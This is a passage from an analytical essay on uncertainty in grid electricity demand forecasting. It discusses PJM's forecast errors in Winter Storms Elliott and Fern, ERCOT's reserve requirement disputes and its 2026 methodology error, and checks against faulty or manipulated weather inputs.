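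PJM relies more on its staff's judgement. According to its report on Elliott, three weather forecasts feed several demand models, and a program combines the models' outputs into a weighted average. Staff then adjust the average based on what they know about each model's weaknesses. Disagreement between the models could serve as a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, but the report doesn't mention using it this way. After the storm, PJM planned to identify conditions that would trigger extra reserves. FERC and NERC advised operators to consider a wider range of outcomes several days ahead, covering fuel, power stations, transmission and neighbouring grids as well as demand.

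Neither operator's published account describes using uncertainty in a neural network's parameters to set reserves. During Elliott, the nearest equivalent was the staff's doubt about the forecast.

Recent forecasts have missed in both directions. New England underestimated demand in June 2025, while PJM forecast its record summer peak of 2026 well. In Winter Storm Fern, in late January 2026, PJM overestimated demand, the opposite of its error in Elliott. *Winter Storm Fern* (2026), by PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, reports that PJM expected demand to exceed its winter record of 147 GW. Demand stayed below 140 GW, so at least one forecast was more than 7 GW too high. PJM gave building closures and milder temperatures than forecast as possible reasons. Smith and Kimmel's *System Operations Report* (February 2026) puts the average hourly error for that January at only 1.73%, so the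 monthly average again doesn't show how large the errors were on the days that matter most.

### When intervals are too wide

Texas has argued for years about how much uncertainty it should pay to cover. ERCOT introduced the 10-minute reserve in 2023, and the state's market monitor estimated that it had cost $608 million since June of that year (RTO Insider, *ERCOT IMM Raises Concerns over Newest Ancillary Service*). The monitor also objected to the 2026 method in comments published with Mago's recommendation, calculating that an average of 2.1 GW of the two reserves would keep the annual chance of forced blackouts to 10%. ERCOT proposed 5.1 GW, and the monitor argued that about 2 GW of this added no reliability.

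Much of this dispute is about which event to prevent. ERCOT wants to avoid a Watch, an early warning that reserves are low, while the monitor wants to avoid blackouts. They also disagree about how far ahead to measure forecast errors, and a perfect probability distribution would not settle either question. ERCOT measures errors six hours ahead, and the monitor suggested three as a compromise. Mago (2026), in *Preview of ERCOT Recommendation regarding 2027 ERCOT Methodologies*, accepts that a shorter period would reduce the reserve requirement but expects that ERCOT would then have to order more power stations to run.

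In July 2026 ERCOT found that it had been buying much less reserve than its own method required. ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026) explains that mistakes in processing the forecast errors and faults in the optimisation had made net load look too predictable. The correct requirement was about 3,700 MW higher on average. ERCOT reported that the shortfall caused no reliability problems, partly because new batteries had left more spare capacity than expected.

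Seven months without an emergency is weak evidence about a standard of one event in ten years. If the shortfall had raised the risk to one event every two years, there would still be about a 75% chance of seeing none in that time. McDonald and Reimers (2026), writing for the market monitor in *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, give better evidence that ERCOT's model overstates the risk. They point out that it predicted a significant number of Watches for 2026 that never happened. Holt and Ögelman (2026), writing for the Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility, in *Comments on ERCOT’s 2027 Ancillary Service Methodology*, were instead concerned that ERCOT might order more power stations to run outside the market to make up for the shortfall.

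Overestimating risk can also make warnings less effective. Suppose demand forecasts are seriously wrong on five days a year, and an alarm based on interval width catches four of them. If it also sounds on 5% of the other 360 days, control room staff get 18 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in five is real, and busy staff may start to ignore the alarms. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more of the bad days.

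An interval can also be too wide to plan with. The Gaussian process described earlier has a 90% half-width of up to 13.6 GW far from its training data. Around a forecast of 130 GW, that gives a range of 116 to 144 GW, from a fairly routine winter peak to above PJM's winter record at the time of Elliott. Buying reserve for the whole range might waste money, but the width would still be a good reason for someone to find out which input is unusual and decide whether the model can handle it.

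### Alternatives to widening the interval

An alarm for unusual inputs gives the same prompt more directly. Before Elliott, a program could have compared the forecast temperature drop with the largest one in the training data. The US National Weather Service was predicting severe cold by 14 December, so an early alarm was possible, even if the speed of the drop became clear only later. The alarm does not depend on disagreement between networks, so it would still sound when the networks in a deep ensemble shared a mistake. But it gives no figure in megawatts, and it would also sound on unusual days when demand is easy to forecast. PJM's staff had already recognised that the weather was unusual, so the alarm would have added little in this case.

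Widening the interval doesn't change the central forecast, but a physical model can improve it. FERC and NERC say that heat pumps need backup from electric resistance heating in severe cold. At −10°F (−23°C), a home's hourly electricity use can be up to four times its level at freezing. If a million homes each use 2 kW for heating at freezing, their total heating demand could rise from 2 to 8 GW. A model that includes this relation can predict the rise even if the training data contain no example of it.

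But the physical model requires the number of homes with heat pumps, and it doesn't account for how people behave over Christmas. PJM also found no large shift to electric heating that would explain its underestimates. Physical knowledge can also be wrong outside the data. For example, the Texas demand curve keeps getting steeper in the heat even after air conditioners reach their limit.

The simplest option is to add a fixed margin for extreme weather. Two of the eight operators that FERC and NERC studied, Santee Cooper and LG&E/KU, added an allowance for forecast error to their demand forecasts, and they had the smallest average errors for 24 December. This is weak evidence for the method, because nearly every forecast was too low and any upward adjustment would have helped. In Winter Storm Fern, the same allowance would have made PJM's forecast worse.

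Adding a margin to reserves instead of to the forecast avoids that problem, though it means holding some unnecessary reserve in storms like Fern. The margin is also easy to explain and test. A Bayesian interval has to do better than this margin to justify its complexity, for example by distinguishing cold days the model can forecast well from those it can't. None of the demand studies described earlier tests whether a Bayesian interval can do that.

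### Faulty and manipulated inputs

A wider interval can reveal a faulty temperature feed if the fault produces values unlike the training data. For example, if a broken sensor reports −40°C in July, a distance-aware model should produce a very wide interval. A basic plausibility check on the temperature would catch the same fault without a neural network.

Plausible input errors are more dangerous than implausible ones. If Texas is heading for 35°C but a stuck feed still shows 30°C, the forecast would be 12.7 GW too low on the demand curve that Abubakkar and colleagues use. The interval would stay narrow because 30°C is normal in a Texas summer. The posterior describes uncertainty about the model's parameters assuming its inputs are correct, so it can't show that they are wrong.

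An attacker who can change a forecasting model's inputs may be able to change the width of its prediction interval as well as the forecast, because the model calculates both from those inputs. Making an extreme day look ordinary could narrow the interval just when the operator needs a warning. The attacker could also widen it by making ordinary days look extreme, which would waste money on reserves and lead staff to ignore later warnings. How easily an attacker could do either depends on the model and on which inputs they control.

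Protection against corrupted weather data has to come from information that the attacker or the fault doesn't affect. PJM receives forecasts from three weather companies for 28 stations. If one company's feed shows 30°C and the other two show 35°C, the disagreement is a warning, regardless of how wide the demand model's interval is. This check fails if all three companies depend on the same corrupted source. Metered demand is another check, but it arrives late and can mislead, as it did on the morning of 23 December 2022.

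The uncertainty calculation needs its own checks. In 2026, ERCOT mistakenly used faulty inputs that made the grid look more predictable than it was, which is an effect an attacker might want. ERCOT announced the problem almost seven months after the requirements took effect.
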